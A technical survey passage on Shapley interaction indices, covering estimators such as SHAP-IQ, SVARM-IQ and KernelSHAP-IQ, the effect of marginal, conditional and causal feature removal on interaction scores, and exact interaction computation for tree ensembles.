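- **Text:** a DistilBERT sentiment classifier on 50 film reviews of 14 tokens each, with absent tokens masked.
- **Images:** ResNet18, an image classifier, on 50 photographs divided into 14 superpixels, with absent superpixels replaced by average values.
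- **Synthetic games:** 50 games with 30 features, each a random sum of AND games over groups of all sizes.

For text and images, the SHAP-IQ paper computed the true scores from all 16,384 coalitions. For the synthetic games, the AND structure gives the true scores directly. The paper compared the methods by their average squared error and by how many of the ten strongest interactions each one found.

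SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling for SII on both real models and for STI triples on the language model. For Faith-SHAP triples, however, the regression described in the previous section was more accurate than SHAP-IQ. On the synthetic games, SHAP-IQ estimated pairs more accurately than every other method, including the regression for Faith-SHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues concluded that no method is best in every case.

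The way regression works helps explain the two results for Faith-SHAP. Regression assumes that a formula with single features and small groups describes v reasonably well. If v is exactly additive, regression can recover it without error from a few well-chosen coalitions, whereas SHAP-IQ's estimates still fluctuate. The synthetic games contain many large groups, which the regression formula cannot represent.

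SHAP-IQ also covers Faith-SHAP only for groups of the maximum size. Fumagalli and colleagues had no closed formula for the weights on discrete derivatives for smaller groups. The Möbius formula determines these weights, so there is no mathematical obstacle to extending the published method to smaller groups.

They unexpectedly found that the exact part of SHAP-IQ alone was more accurate than the full estimator when they combined estimates for groups of up to four features into k-SII scores. Leaving out the random draws introduces a bias but removes all the sampling noise, as in the additive example above. Combining scores of several orders would otherwise amplify that noise.

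They also explained a model's prediction for a 23-token review that calls a cannibal film gruesome, adds that "it's not bad" and tells anyone who likes Hannibal "you'll love this". An exact explanation would take about 8.4 million calls to the model. The estimated scores of order 3 were strongly positive for "is, not", for "not, bad" and for the triple "'ll, love, this".

### Stratified sampling with SVARM-IQ

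*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces the noise by sorting coalitions into strata, or groups that should have similar values. For a pair, a coalition's stratum depends on which of the two features it contains and how many other features it contains. With 14 features, each pair has 4 · 13 = 52 strata. SVARM-IQ averages v within each stratum and combines the averages using the weights of the chosen index.

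Each coalition belongs to exactly one stratum of every pair, so one call still updates every score. The remaining error comes only from differences within strata. In the additive example with four features, all coalitions in a stratum have the same value, so one draw from each stratum gives an exact answer. For SII pairs, Kolpaczki and colleagues proved that the expected squared error is at most 2/m times the sum of the within-stratum variances. The proof assumes that the method first draws once from every stratum it does not evaluate exactly, and m is the number of calls left after those draws.

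SVARM-IQ estimated SII for pairs and triples more accurately than SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling in tests on DistilBERT and a vision transformer (an image model that processes a picture as a grid of patches). It was also more accurate than both for STI on ResNet18, but regression again had the lowest error for Faith-SHAP.

In one example, the vision transformer classified a photograph of two Labradors divided into 16 patches. With 5,000 of the 65,536 possible calls, SVARM-IQ's scores looked almost identical to the exact ones, while those from permutation sampling were visibly inaccurate. All the single-patch scores were positive. Pairs of patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and a mouth, had positive interactions, while pairs that both showed eyes had negative ones.

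Stratification uses more memory as groups get larger. With 14 features, there are 4,732 strata for all pairs together and 34,944 for all triples. Kolpaczki and colleagues suggest using coarser strata or fewer groups to reduce this.

### Regression for SII with KernelSHAP-IQ

The success of regression for Faith-SHAP raised the question of whether SII scores are also the solution of a regression. In 2023, Fumagalli and colleagues considered this unlikely. A year later, the same group found such a regression for pairs. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, fit the scores in stages rather than all at once:

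1. Fit the Shapley values, as KernelSHAP does.
2. Subtract the predictions of this linear fit from v.
3. Fit the pair scores to what remains. In this stage, the prediction for a coalition is minus half the sum of the scores of all pairs that it splits, meaning pairs with exactly one member present.

In the four-feature AND game, each feature's Shapley value is 1/4, so the linear fit predicts 1/4 for a coalition of one feature. That coalition splits three pairs, each with an SII of 1/3, so the second stage subtracts 1/2. The result is −1/4, which matches the k-SII prediction for this coalition in the previous section.

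In the second stage, a coalition of t of the d features has weight 1/C(d − 4, t − 2), but coalitions with at most one feature present or at most one absent have a very large weight. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the solution is exactly SII for pairs when there are at least four features. For larger groups, they state a conjecture and support it with numerical checks. They also tested a shortcut that fits all orders in one regression. It is accurate with few calls, but its interaction scores don't converge to SII as the number of calls grows.

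KernelSHAP-IQ clearly outperformed permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ for pairs on two regression tasks, predicting bike rentals and California house prices. On the language model, it was about as good as SVARM-IQ for pairs and better for triples. Its main weakness is that errors carry over from one stage to the next, so poor estimates for small groups also make those for larger groups worse.

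For a San Francisco property in the house-price data with a predicted price of $454,000, the Shapley values for longitude and latitude were both positive. When pair scores were added, the separate contribution of latitude almost disappeared, and most of it moved to the interaction of latitude and longitude. The model used the exact location rather than latitude alone.

### The shapiq package

These methods are available in the shapiq library, which Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues described in *shapiq* (October 2024). The library then had seven methods for estimating interactions and another seven for Shapley values only. It could also compute 18 indices and related quantities exactly for small games. Thies and colleagues based their experiments on it in May 2026.

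The table shows which indices each sampling or regression method supported in the 2024 version.

| Method | SII and k-SII | STI | Faith-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | yes | yes | no |
| SHAP-IQ | yes | yes | largest groups only |
| SVARM-IQ | yes | yes | largest groups only |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | yes | no | no |
| Faith-SHAP regression | no | no | yes |

Muschalik and colleagues compared the methods on 100 benchmark games, using Shapley values and SII-based scores for pairs and triples. The best method depended on the application. Regression methods such as KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP-IQ performed best for explaining single predictions. The stratified methods performed best for data valuation, where the "features" are training examples and v measures the accuracy of a model trained on them. SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling ranked in the middle.

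The structure of the games may explain these results. In data valuation, a coalition's value depends strongly on its size, because more training data usually produces a better model. Stratified methods group coalitions by size. The Möbius coefficients also showed that the data-valuation games had more high-order interactions than the games for single predictions, which makes them harder to fit with a regression on small groups. This matches the earlier result for synthetic games.

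The benchmark also measured how well exact scores of different orders reproduce v. Pair scores fit v considerably better than Shapley values, but games dominated by larger groups needed a higher order. Muschalik and colleagues recommend k-SII as the default index, although Faith-SHAP fits v best by construction.

### How the error grows with group size

In May 2026, Thies and colleagues showed how quickly the noise in SHAP-IQ's estimator grows. They studied SII scores when each coalition size is equally likely and all coalitions come from random draws. For a group of k ≥ 2 features, the variance is at most a constant times

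M² · d^(k − 1) / m,

where M is the largest absolute value of v, d is the number of features and m is the number of draws. For a single feature, log d replaces d^(k − 1). They also derived matching lower bounds, so the growth is not just an artifact of a loose proof.

Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of draws needed for pairs, quadruples it for triples and multiplies it by eight for groups of four. With 100 features, d^(k − 1) is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and a million for groups of four.

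Rare coalitions with large weights cause most of this growth. With 14 features and equally likely coalition sizes, the chance of drawing the coalition that contains only a given pair is 1 in 1,365. Its weight in the pair's SII is 1/13, so a single draw contributes 105 times the coalition's value. The same factor applies to the coalition that contains every feature except the pair.

SHAP-IQ treats small and large coalitions exactly, which removes the most extreme of these contributions, and its default sampling also favors such coalitions, so the bound does not describe the default method exactly. The default sampling probabilities reduce the variance mainly when there are many features. With these probabilities, and still without an exact part, Thies and colleagues' general variance formula gives a factor of about 40 in front of M²/m for pairs among 14 features, compared with 45 when all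 coalition sizes are equally likely. With 100 features, the factors are about 107 and 223.

According to Thies and colleagues, SHAP-IQ takes little computation beyond the model calls but is inaccurate, while KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs many calls, and its own computing time grows with the square of the number of features. Because the variance depends on M², they reduce it by first fitting a simpler model to v and then sampling only the difference between the two, a method they call ProxySHAP.

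*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) also saves model calls, by using known structure in the input. It is designed for models that make predictions about graphs, such as molecules, where the features are atoms joined by bonds. It fits a compact formula whose structure follows the bonds, then computes Shapley values and SII scores from the formula without further model calls. On molecular data, about 50 calls were enough for Shapley values with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones, 10 to 100 times fewer than SHAP-IQ needed. The saving depends on interactions being mostly local. If distant atoms interact strongly, the formula needs many more parameters or a different structure.

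## How correlated features change the interaction scores

Correlation between features can affect Faith-SHAP and SHAP-IQ scores only through the removal method, which supplies values for the absent features. Faith-SHAP fits a polynomial to the value function v, and SHAP-IQ estimates scores from sampled values of v. Both take v as given and don't adjust for correlation. The same holds for SII, k-SII and STI.

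*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that a machine-learning model, unlike a cooperative game, does not come with a value for every coalition. Researchers have to construct the value function v, and they disagree about how.

### The three removal methods

Let f be the model, x the input, S the coalition and R the remaining features, which are absent. X is a random row of the data, and E[...] is an average over such rows.

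- **Baseline removal:** v(S) = f(x_S, b_R), where b is the baseline.
- **Marginal removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The absent features all come from the same row, so they stay correlated with each other but not with the present features.
- **Conditional removal:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only rows that match the input on all present features.

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". Others call baseline and marginal removal "off-manifold", because they can create inputs unlike any in the data, and conditional removal "on-manifold".

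Baseline, marginal and conditional removal sometimes give the same result. In their 2025 paper on functional ANOVA, Fumagalli and colleagues proved that marginal removal equals baseline removal for a linear model if the baseline is each feature's average. If the features are independent, conditional removal equals marginal removal for any model. Baseline and marginal removal can still differ for nonlinear models, even without correlation. For example, if the model is x² and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the feature's effect at x = 1 is 1 under baseline removal at zero, but 0 under marginal removal because the average of x² over the data is 1.

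Baseline removal also needs less computation than the other two methods, because it evaluates the model once per coalition while they average over many samples. Fumagalli and colleagues used 512 samples per coalition, so an estimate based on 1,000 coalitions would need 512,000 evaluations.

### Two models with correlated features

Suppose two features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). When one feature equals 1, the other averages 0.9. The table shows the results of the three removal methods for a sum and a product, with a baseline of 0.

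| Model | Removal | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | baseline | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | marginal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | conditional | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | −1.8 |
| x1 · x2 | baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 · x2 | marginal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| x1 · x2 | conditional | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

For the sum, baseline and marginal removal correctly give an interaction score of 0. Under conditional removal, knowing either feature alone gives an expected output of 1.9. Adding the second feature then raises the output by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 when it comes first, so the interaction score is −1.8. Because the model only adds the two features, this score measures how much information they share.

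For the product, all three scores differ. Baseline removal gives 1, the coefficient of x1x2 in the model. Marginal removal gives 1.9 because it draws both features from the same row when both are absent, and their average product is 0.9. Correlation can therefore affect marginal scores too, but only through features that are absent together. Under conditional removal, the expected product is 0.9 whether one feature is known or neither is, so the pair's score is 0.1.

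Fumagalli and colleagues derived general formulas for such models. For standard normal features with correlation ρ, they simplify to:

- x1 + x2, conditional: −ρ(x1 + x2)
- x1x2, baseline: (x1 − b1)(x2 − b2)
- x1x2, marginal: x1x2 + ρ
- x1x2, conditional: x1x2 + ρ − ρ(x1² + x2²)

The conditional score of the sum changes sign with the input. It is −1.8 at (1, 1), 0 at (1, −1) and 1.8 at (−1, −1), so a reader who treated it as a property of the model would find synergy for some people and redundancy for others. Baseline scores have the weakness that they depend on the chosen baseline. Moving both baseline values from 0 to −1 raises the product's score at (1, 1) from 1 to 4.

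SHAP values do not show these differences. The two features play identical roles at (1, 1), so each one's SHAP value is half of v({1, 2}) − v(∅). For the sum, this is 1 under every removal method. For the product, it is 0.05 under both marginal and conditional removal, although the pair's interaction score is 1.9 under marginal removal and 0.1 under conditional.

k-SII, STI and Faith-SHAP all give the additive model the same pair score, −1.8, under conditional removal. With two features and a maximum order of 2, the only coalition that excludes both features is the empty one, so all three indices return the pair's Möbius coefficient.

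### Functional ANOVA

Fumagalli and colleagues explain these differences with functional ANOVA, a statistical method that splits a function into a constant, effects of single features, effects of pairs and so on:

f(x) = f∅ + sum of f_i(x_i) + sum of f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

The effect of a group S is the model's expected output when only that group is known, minus the constant and the effects of all smaller subgroups. At the explained input, this effect equals the Möbius coefficient m(S). Computing the expected output requires a rule for the unknown features, so each removal method produces its own decomposition. The scores 0 and −1.8 for x1 + x2 are therefore each correct for a different decomposition of the same function.

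The framework sorts explanation methods by how they remove features and how much of the effects of larger groups they include. A *pure* score for a group is its own Möbius coefficient. A *full* score adds the coefficients of all larger groups that contain it, and a *partial* score adds only a share of them, as the Shapley value does. Fumagalli and colleagues list Faith-SHAP and STI as partial scores with baseline removal, and k-SII under marginal and conditional removal. These pairings reflect how the original papers presented the indices, but Faith-SHAP works with any value function, so users can also combine it with marginal or conditional removal.

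To show the effect of correlation, Fumagalli and colleagues drew four standard normal features in which every pair had the same correlation: 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target was

2x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3

plus a little noise, so the fourth feature played no part. They fitted a linear regression with the correct terms to 10,000 samples, reached an R² above 0.99 and explained the prediction at (1, 1, 1, 1). Without correlation, the three removal methods agreed. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional removal gave all four features, including the irrelevant one, about the same large pure effect.

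The experiment reported only scores for single features, but exact values for both single features and pairs follow from the formula. At a correlation of 0.9, each feature's effect when it is the first or the last to be added is:

| Removal | Feature 1, first / last | Feature 2, first / last | Feature 3, first / last | Feature 4, first / last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
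| marginal | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2.9 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| conditional | 6.5 / 0.14 | 6.5 / 0.14 | 6.5 / 0.11 | 6.4 / 0 |

Under conditional removal, the first feature added provides almost all the information about the output, and the last adds almost none. This produces strong negative interactions, even for pairs that include feature 4, which the model does not use. For features 1 and 4, the Möbius coefficient is −6.1, and SII, which also averages over larger coalitions, is −2.1. Both scores are 0 under baseline and marginal removal.

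### The case for marginal removal

The main objection to conditional removal is that it can assign credit to features the model does not use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. Two binary features are always equal, each value is equally likely, and the model is f(x1, x2) = x1. At the input (1, 1), conditional removal gives v(∅) = 1/2 and a value of 1 for every other coalition. The second feature then has a SHAP value of 1/4, although the model does not use it. The pair's interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2. Under marginal removal, both scores are 0.

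Janzing and colleagues note that this is consistent with the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v and not to the model f. It gives zero to features that never change v. The second feature does change v, because knowing it reveals the first. Faith-SHAP's dummy axiom also depends on a feature's effect on v, not on f.

Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for marginal removal. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, however the real features affect one another. To measure the effect of one input, an experimenter would set it by hand and sample the others from their usual distribution, without conditioning on the input that was set. They therefore consider marginal removal the correct definition. Lundberg and Lee had introduced it only as an approximation to conditional removal,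 and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from "improving" SHAP by making that approximation more accurate.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued that v(S) should be the best guess of the prediction given only the features in S. They used the conditional expectation because it has the smallest expected squared error. Features in observational data are rarely independent, and they warned that assuming independence can make explanations very wrong, even for a linear model. This warning assumes that conditional SHAP values are correct. Janzing and colleagues would treat the difference between the two sets of values as an error in the conditional ones.

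### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal can evaluate a model on impossible inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes that in census data it can combine a marital status of "never married" with the relationship "husband". The model has no training examples for such a person, so its prediction may be arbitrary, but that prediction gets the same weight in the scores as any other.

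Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how often this leads to a wrong explanation. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an ensemble of random trees for detecting outliers, separated the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the five largest SHAP values to the first five features.

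With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations with conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal fills in absent features from unrelated points, which breaks the agreement between features, so it created outliers even in coalitions with none of the five deviating features. This is strong evidence against marginal removal when the task depends on the correlations. However, the experiment gave conditional removal an advantage, because Frye and colleagues knew the true distribution and could sample from it directly.

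Fumagalli and colleagues found a related problem in a neural network that predicts California house prices. Under marginal removal, the predictions were worse with only a property's latitude or only its longitude than with neither. They attribute this to the removal method and advise caution in interpreting pure scores for model performance when that method breaks the dependence between features.

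Marginal scores can also differ greatly between models that are almost indistinguishable on real data. At a correlation of 0.9, the product x1x2 is close to an additive function:

0.497(x1² + x2²) − 0.094.

This additive function reproduces 98.9% of the product's variance, because the two features usually have similar values. At (1, 1), marginal removal gives an interaction of 1.9 for the product and 0 for the additive function, while conditional removal gives 0.1 and 0, respectively. The two functions differ mainly in rare cases such as (1, −1), where the product is −1 and the additive function is 0.9. A user who wants to know what the model would do in such cases needs the marginal score, but for someone interested only in typical cases, 1.9 greatly exaggerates the difference.

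The same property makes it possible to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its marginal importance score for sex was zero. Its conditional scores stayed similar to the original's. The remaining features evidently contained enough information about sex to replace it.

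### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. Marginal removal shows which inputs the model uses, and conditional removal shows which features carry information about its output. They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit under conditional removal because it correlates with the inputs. They suggest this can help detect bias when a model relies on substitutes for a feature that its developers deliberately excluded.

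In their first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether loan applicants would default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a feature's marginal SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that the test measures. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

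In the second test, on scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they spread credit to the genes the lasso had left out. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, also improved recovery with marginal values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours to prepare the conditional calculation.

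This distinction matters even more for interactions than for single scores. A marginal or baseline pair score of an additive model is always zero, so a non-zero exact score proves that the model combines features non-additively somewhere, possibly in a region without data. A conditional pair score doesn't support this conclusion, because it may come from the model, the correlation or both, and the two contributions can cancel. To find out whether a model uses an interaction, it is therefore better to start with marginal or baseline removal, then check whether the altered inputs are plausible.

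Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that keeps the marginal question but fills in absent features only in ways that produce realistic inputs. Yeh and colleagues propose another, the joint baseline value function, which uses both the model and the data density. They show that even exact conditional scores can be manipulated by changing how the model behaves where data is sparse, and they derive their function from axioms that include robustness to such changes. The trade-off is that the function does not satisfy some of the usual attribution axioms.

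### LIME's independent sampling

LIME has the same problem as marginal removal. *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of teaching slides from the Munich statistics group SLDS LMU, warns that LIME's common sampling strategies ignore correlation, so unlikely points can shape the local model. Because LIME draws each feature's bin independently, one sample in 16 has the first feature in its lowest quarter and the second in its highest. If the two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one real case in 2,000 has this combination.

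If the model has interactions, its behavior on these unrealistic feature combinations changes LIME's coefficients. Additive models don't have this problem. The local R² doesn't reveal it, since LIME computes R² on the same samples.

SLDS LMU suggests two remedies. One is to sample from the actual distribution near the input, which is difficult with many features or a mix of numerical and categorical ones. The other is to fit the local model to training data, which works only if there are enough cases near the input.

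Unrealistic samples also let a developer hide a system's bias. The slides describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which the developer adds a classifier that recognizes LIME's artificial inputs. The system makes biased decisions for real people but uses an unbiased model for inputs it detects as artificial, so the explanation looks harmless.

### Estimating the conditional distribution

Conditional removal requires the distribution of the absent features given the present ones for every coalition, and the training data rarely provide it directly. Averaging only over rows that match the input on all present features is correct in principle, but with continuous features, usually only the input itself matches. Yeh and colleagues point out that all features then get equal SHAP values, regardless of the model.

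If each feature alone identifies the row, v equals f(x) for every non-empty coalition. This is an OR game, and each pair's Möbius coefficient is the average prediction minus f(x). Every pair would therefore appear equally and strongly redundant. A popular alternative is to train a flexible network to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs, but Yeh and colleagues proved that this has the same solution when the network fits the training data perfectly. Strong regularization can prevent this, but the result then depends on the regularization.

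Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared six classes of methods:

- **Independence** ignores the dependence and is the same as marginal removal.
- **Empirical** methods give more weight to training rows that resemble the input on the present features.
- **Parametric** methods assume a family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal.
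- **Generative** methods train a model to produce values for the absent features.
- **Separate regression** trains one model per coalition to predict the output from the present features.
- **Surrogate regression** trains one model for all coalitions, with markers for the absent features.

Parametric methods were the most accurate when their assumptions were almost correct. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend a generative method or a regression of the same form as the model being explained. Regression methods take longer to train than sampling methods take to set up, but they then explain predictions faster. Separate regression requires one model for each coalition except the empty and the full one, which comes to 1,022 models for ten features.

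Errors in estimating v matter more for interactions than for single features. A pair's discrete derivative combines four values of v, and a triple's combines eight. If the errors in those values are independent and similar in size, the typical error is twice that of a single value for a pair's derivative and almost three times for a triple's. Sampling more coalitions with SHAP-IQ would not correct a bias in v, because the estimates would converge to the exact scores of the biased value function.

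### Causal removal

A fourth removal method, do-Shapley, is based on the effects of changing features in the real world. Its value function is v(S) = E[Y | do(S = x_S)], the expected outcome Y after an intervention sets the features in S to their values in the input. The intervention can also change other features that causally depend on those in S. Janzing and colleagues also use the do-operator, but they apply it to the inputs of a program, where changing one input doesn't change the others.

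The interaction scores then depend on the causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. For Y = x1 + x2 with the earlier correlation of 0.9, the interaction at (1, 1) is 0 if a common cause produces the correlation, because setting one feature to 1 leaves the other at an average of 0. If feature 1 causes feature 2 instead, setting feature 1 to 1 raises feature 2 to an average of 0.9, but setting feature 2 to 1 leaves feature 1 at an average of 0. Then v({1}) = 1.9 and v({2}) = 1, so the interaction is 2 − 1.9 − 1 + 0 = −0.9. The data are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which score is right.

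*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita et al., 2026) uses the causal graph to reduce the computation. If feature 3 lies on every causal path from feature 1 to the outcome, setting feature 1 makes no difference once feature 3 is set, so many coalitions have the same value. The exact method takes time proportional to the number of distinct values, which ranges from about d to 2^d depending on the graph. The paper also extends the method to Shapley interaction indices. In the example, the Möbius coefficient of features 1 and 3 is the negative of the effect of feature 1 alone, because setting feature 3 blocks that effect.

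Before computing anything, users need to know whether the data and the graph determine the effects of the interventions. Earlier methods had to check this for each distinct coalition they encountered. Witter and colleagues proved that checking the d single-feature interventions is enough. Users still have the harder task of obtaining the graph, which must come from domain knowledge or from an algorithm that may get it wrong.

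### Separating interactions from dependence with DIP

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, approach the problem through global importance, which measures how well features predict the target across a whole dataset. Their method, DIP, starts from v(S), the variance in the target that the best predictor using only the features in S can explain. For two groups of features J and K that together make up the full set, the cooperative impact is

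v(J ∪ K) − v(J) − v(K).

It is positive if the groups predict better together than their separate contributions suggest, and negative if they overlap. Interactions and dependence both affect it, and their effects can cancel. König and colleagues demonstrate this with the target

Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1X2,

where both features are standard normal. With c = 0 and no correlation, each feature explains half the variance and the cooperative impact is 0. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, each feature again explains exactly half and the impact is again 0. No method that uses only these values of v can distinguish the two cases.

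DIP therefore also fits the best predictor of the form g(J) + h(K), which allows interactions within each group but not between them. The interaction part is whatever the unrestricted predictor explains beyond this, and the rest of the cooperative impact comes from dependence. In the second case above, where the total variance is 10.5, the interaction adds 2.7 and the dependence removes 2.7.

For the sum x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.9, the cooperative impact is −3.42, and DIP assigns all of it to dependence. For the product, the interaction part is only 0.02 out of a total variance of 1.81, because an additive function predicts the product almost perfectly. The interaction part thus also depends on the data, and would be larger for the same formula if the features were less correlated.

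König and colleagues applied DIP to house prices. Longitude and latitude were of little use on their own but valuable in combination with the other features, because together they give the exact location. Proximity to the ocean was useful on its own, but the coordinates could replace it. An ordinary importance plot has only one bar per feature, so it shows neither of these facts.

DIP describes relationships in the data rather than the behavior of a particular model, and its scores are averages over all cases. It can show that two features are redundant in a dataset, but it can't correct the pair scores in an explanation of a single prediction.

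## Exact interaction scores for tree ensembles

SHAP-IQ and the other sampling methods treat the model as a black box. When the model is a decision tree, a program can use the tree's structure to compute interaction scores exactly, without evaluating all 2^d coalitions. Because interaction indices are linear, this also works for random forests, which average the outputs of many trees, and for gradient-boosted trees, which add them.

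### One leaf at a time

At each split, a decision tree compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input down one of two branches, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the output. *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* (Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) considers one input and one reference row that supplies the values of absent features. If both rows take the same branch at a split, it doesn't matter there whether the feature is present. If they take different branches, a coalition (a set of present features) takes the input's branch when it includes the split's feature and the reference row's branch when it doesn't.

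A coalition therefore reaches a given leaf only if it contains certain required features and lacks certain excluded ones. Each leaf is a small game, worth the leaf's value to coalitions that meet these conditions and 0 to all others. Thies and colleagues give a closed form for its Möbius coefficients. The coefficient m(S) is non-zero only if S consists of all the required features and any number of the excluded ones. In that case,

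m(S) = (−1)^(number of excluded features in S) · leaf value.

Suppose a leaf has the value 6, requires feature 1 and excludes feature 2. Then m({1}) = 6 and m({1, 2}) = −6, because adding feature 2 sends the coalition to another leaf. The Shapley values are 6 − 6/2 = 3 for feature 1 and −6/2 = −3 for feature 2. They add up to 0 because neither the empty nor the full coalition reaches this leaf.

The scores for a whole tree are the sums of the scores from its leaves. Zern and colleagues illustrate their method with the input (0, 1, 0), the reference row (1, 0, 0) and a tree that splits first on feature 1, then on feature 2 in one branch and feature 3 in the other. The leaf values in the table are invented.

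| Leaf | Value | Requires | Excludes | m(∅) | m({1}) | m({1, 2}) | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Whole tree | | | | 1 | 5 | −4 | 3 | −2 |

No coalition reaches the tree's fourth leaf, because both rows have the same value for feature 3. The interaction of features 1 and 2 is −4.

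A leaf with ten excluded features has 1,024 non-zero Möbius coefficients, but a program does not need to list them. Zern and colleagues derive the SII score directly. If the leaf requires or excludes every member of a group S, the group's score from that leaf is

SII(S) = (−1)^(number of excluded features in S) · [a! · b! / (a + b + 1)!] · leaf value,

where a is the number of required features outside S and b the number of excluded ones. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order with S merged into one player, all the other required features come before S and all the other excluded ones after it. If a leaf requires three features and excludes two, each pair of required features gets 1/12 of the leaf's value.

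For marginal removal, the algorithm repeats this for every row of a background dataset and averages the scores. The result is exact for that dataset.

### Features that never share a path

A leaf contributes 0 to a group's score if the group has a member that the leaf neither requires nor excludes. Two features therefore have an interaction of exactly 0 if they never appear on the same path from root to leaf in any tree. This holds for SII, STI, Faith-SHAP and the Banzhaf index. Likewise, a tree of depth d has no interactions among more than d features, and an ensemble of trees with one split each has no interactions.

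The rule removes most of the computation when there are many features. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 leaves and at most 15 pairs of features on each path, so with 1,000 features, at most 960 of the 499,500 possible pairs can have a non-zero score.

Features that share a path do not necessarily interact. A single tree that computes x1 + x2 for two on/off features must split on both features along every path, but under baseline or marginal removal, its leaves' contributions to the interaction score cancel.

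These results do not apply to conditional removal, under which correlated features can have a non-zero interaction score even when no tree uses both. Zern and colleagues cite a proof by Van den Broeck and colleagues that, in general, no algorithm can compute exact conditional SHAP values for trees in polynomial time.

### The matrix of SHAP interaction values

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes SHAP values for tree ensembles. For T trees with up to L leaves each, M features and a maximum depth of D, TreeSHAP takes on the order of T · L · D² steps instead of T · L · 2^M. With 20 features and trees of depth 6, the last factor is 36 instead of 1,048,576.

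The same paper proposed SHAP interaction values, which use SII to score pairs. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by Lundberg and colleagues, presents them as richer local explanations than ordinary SHAP values.

The scores form a matrix with one row and one column per feature. According to the documentation of the SHAP library, each row adds up to the feature's SHAP value, the diagonal holds the main effects and the other cells hold the interactions. Each pair appears in two cells, so each cell contains half of the pair's SII. The diagonal contains what remains of the SHAP value after subtracting the other cells in its row. For the tree above, the matrix is:

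| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A user who reads only one cell will therefore see −2 for an interaction of −4. The diagonal entries are the order-2 k-SII scores of the single features, but k-SII gives the pair its full score of −4, so anyone comparing the matrix with k-SII scores has to double the off-diagonal cells.

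TreeSHAP computes the matrix using the recursive axiom. For each feature j, it calculates the SHAP values of all other features once with j always present and once with j always absent, and then halves the differences. This multiplies the running time by roughly the number of features.

### Path-dependent removal

TreeSHAP has two versions that fill in absent features differently. Interventional TreeSHAP uses marginal removal with a background dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) explains how and why this version works. Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data because it uses the training counts stored in the tree. It follows the input at splits on present features, and at splits on absent features it follows both branches, weighting each by the share of training rows that took it.

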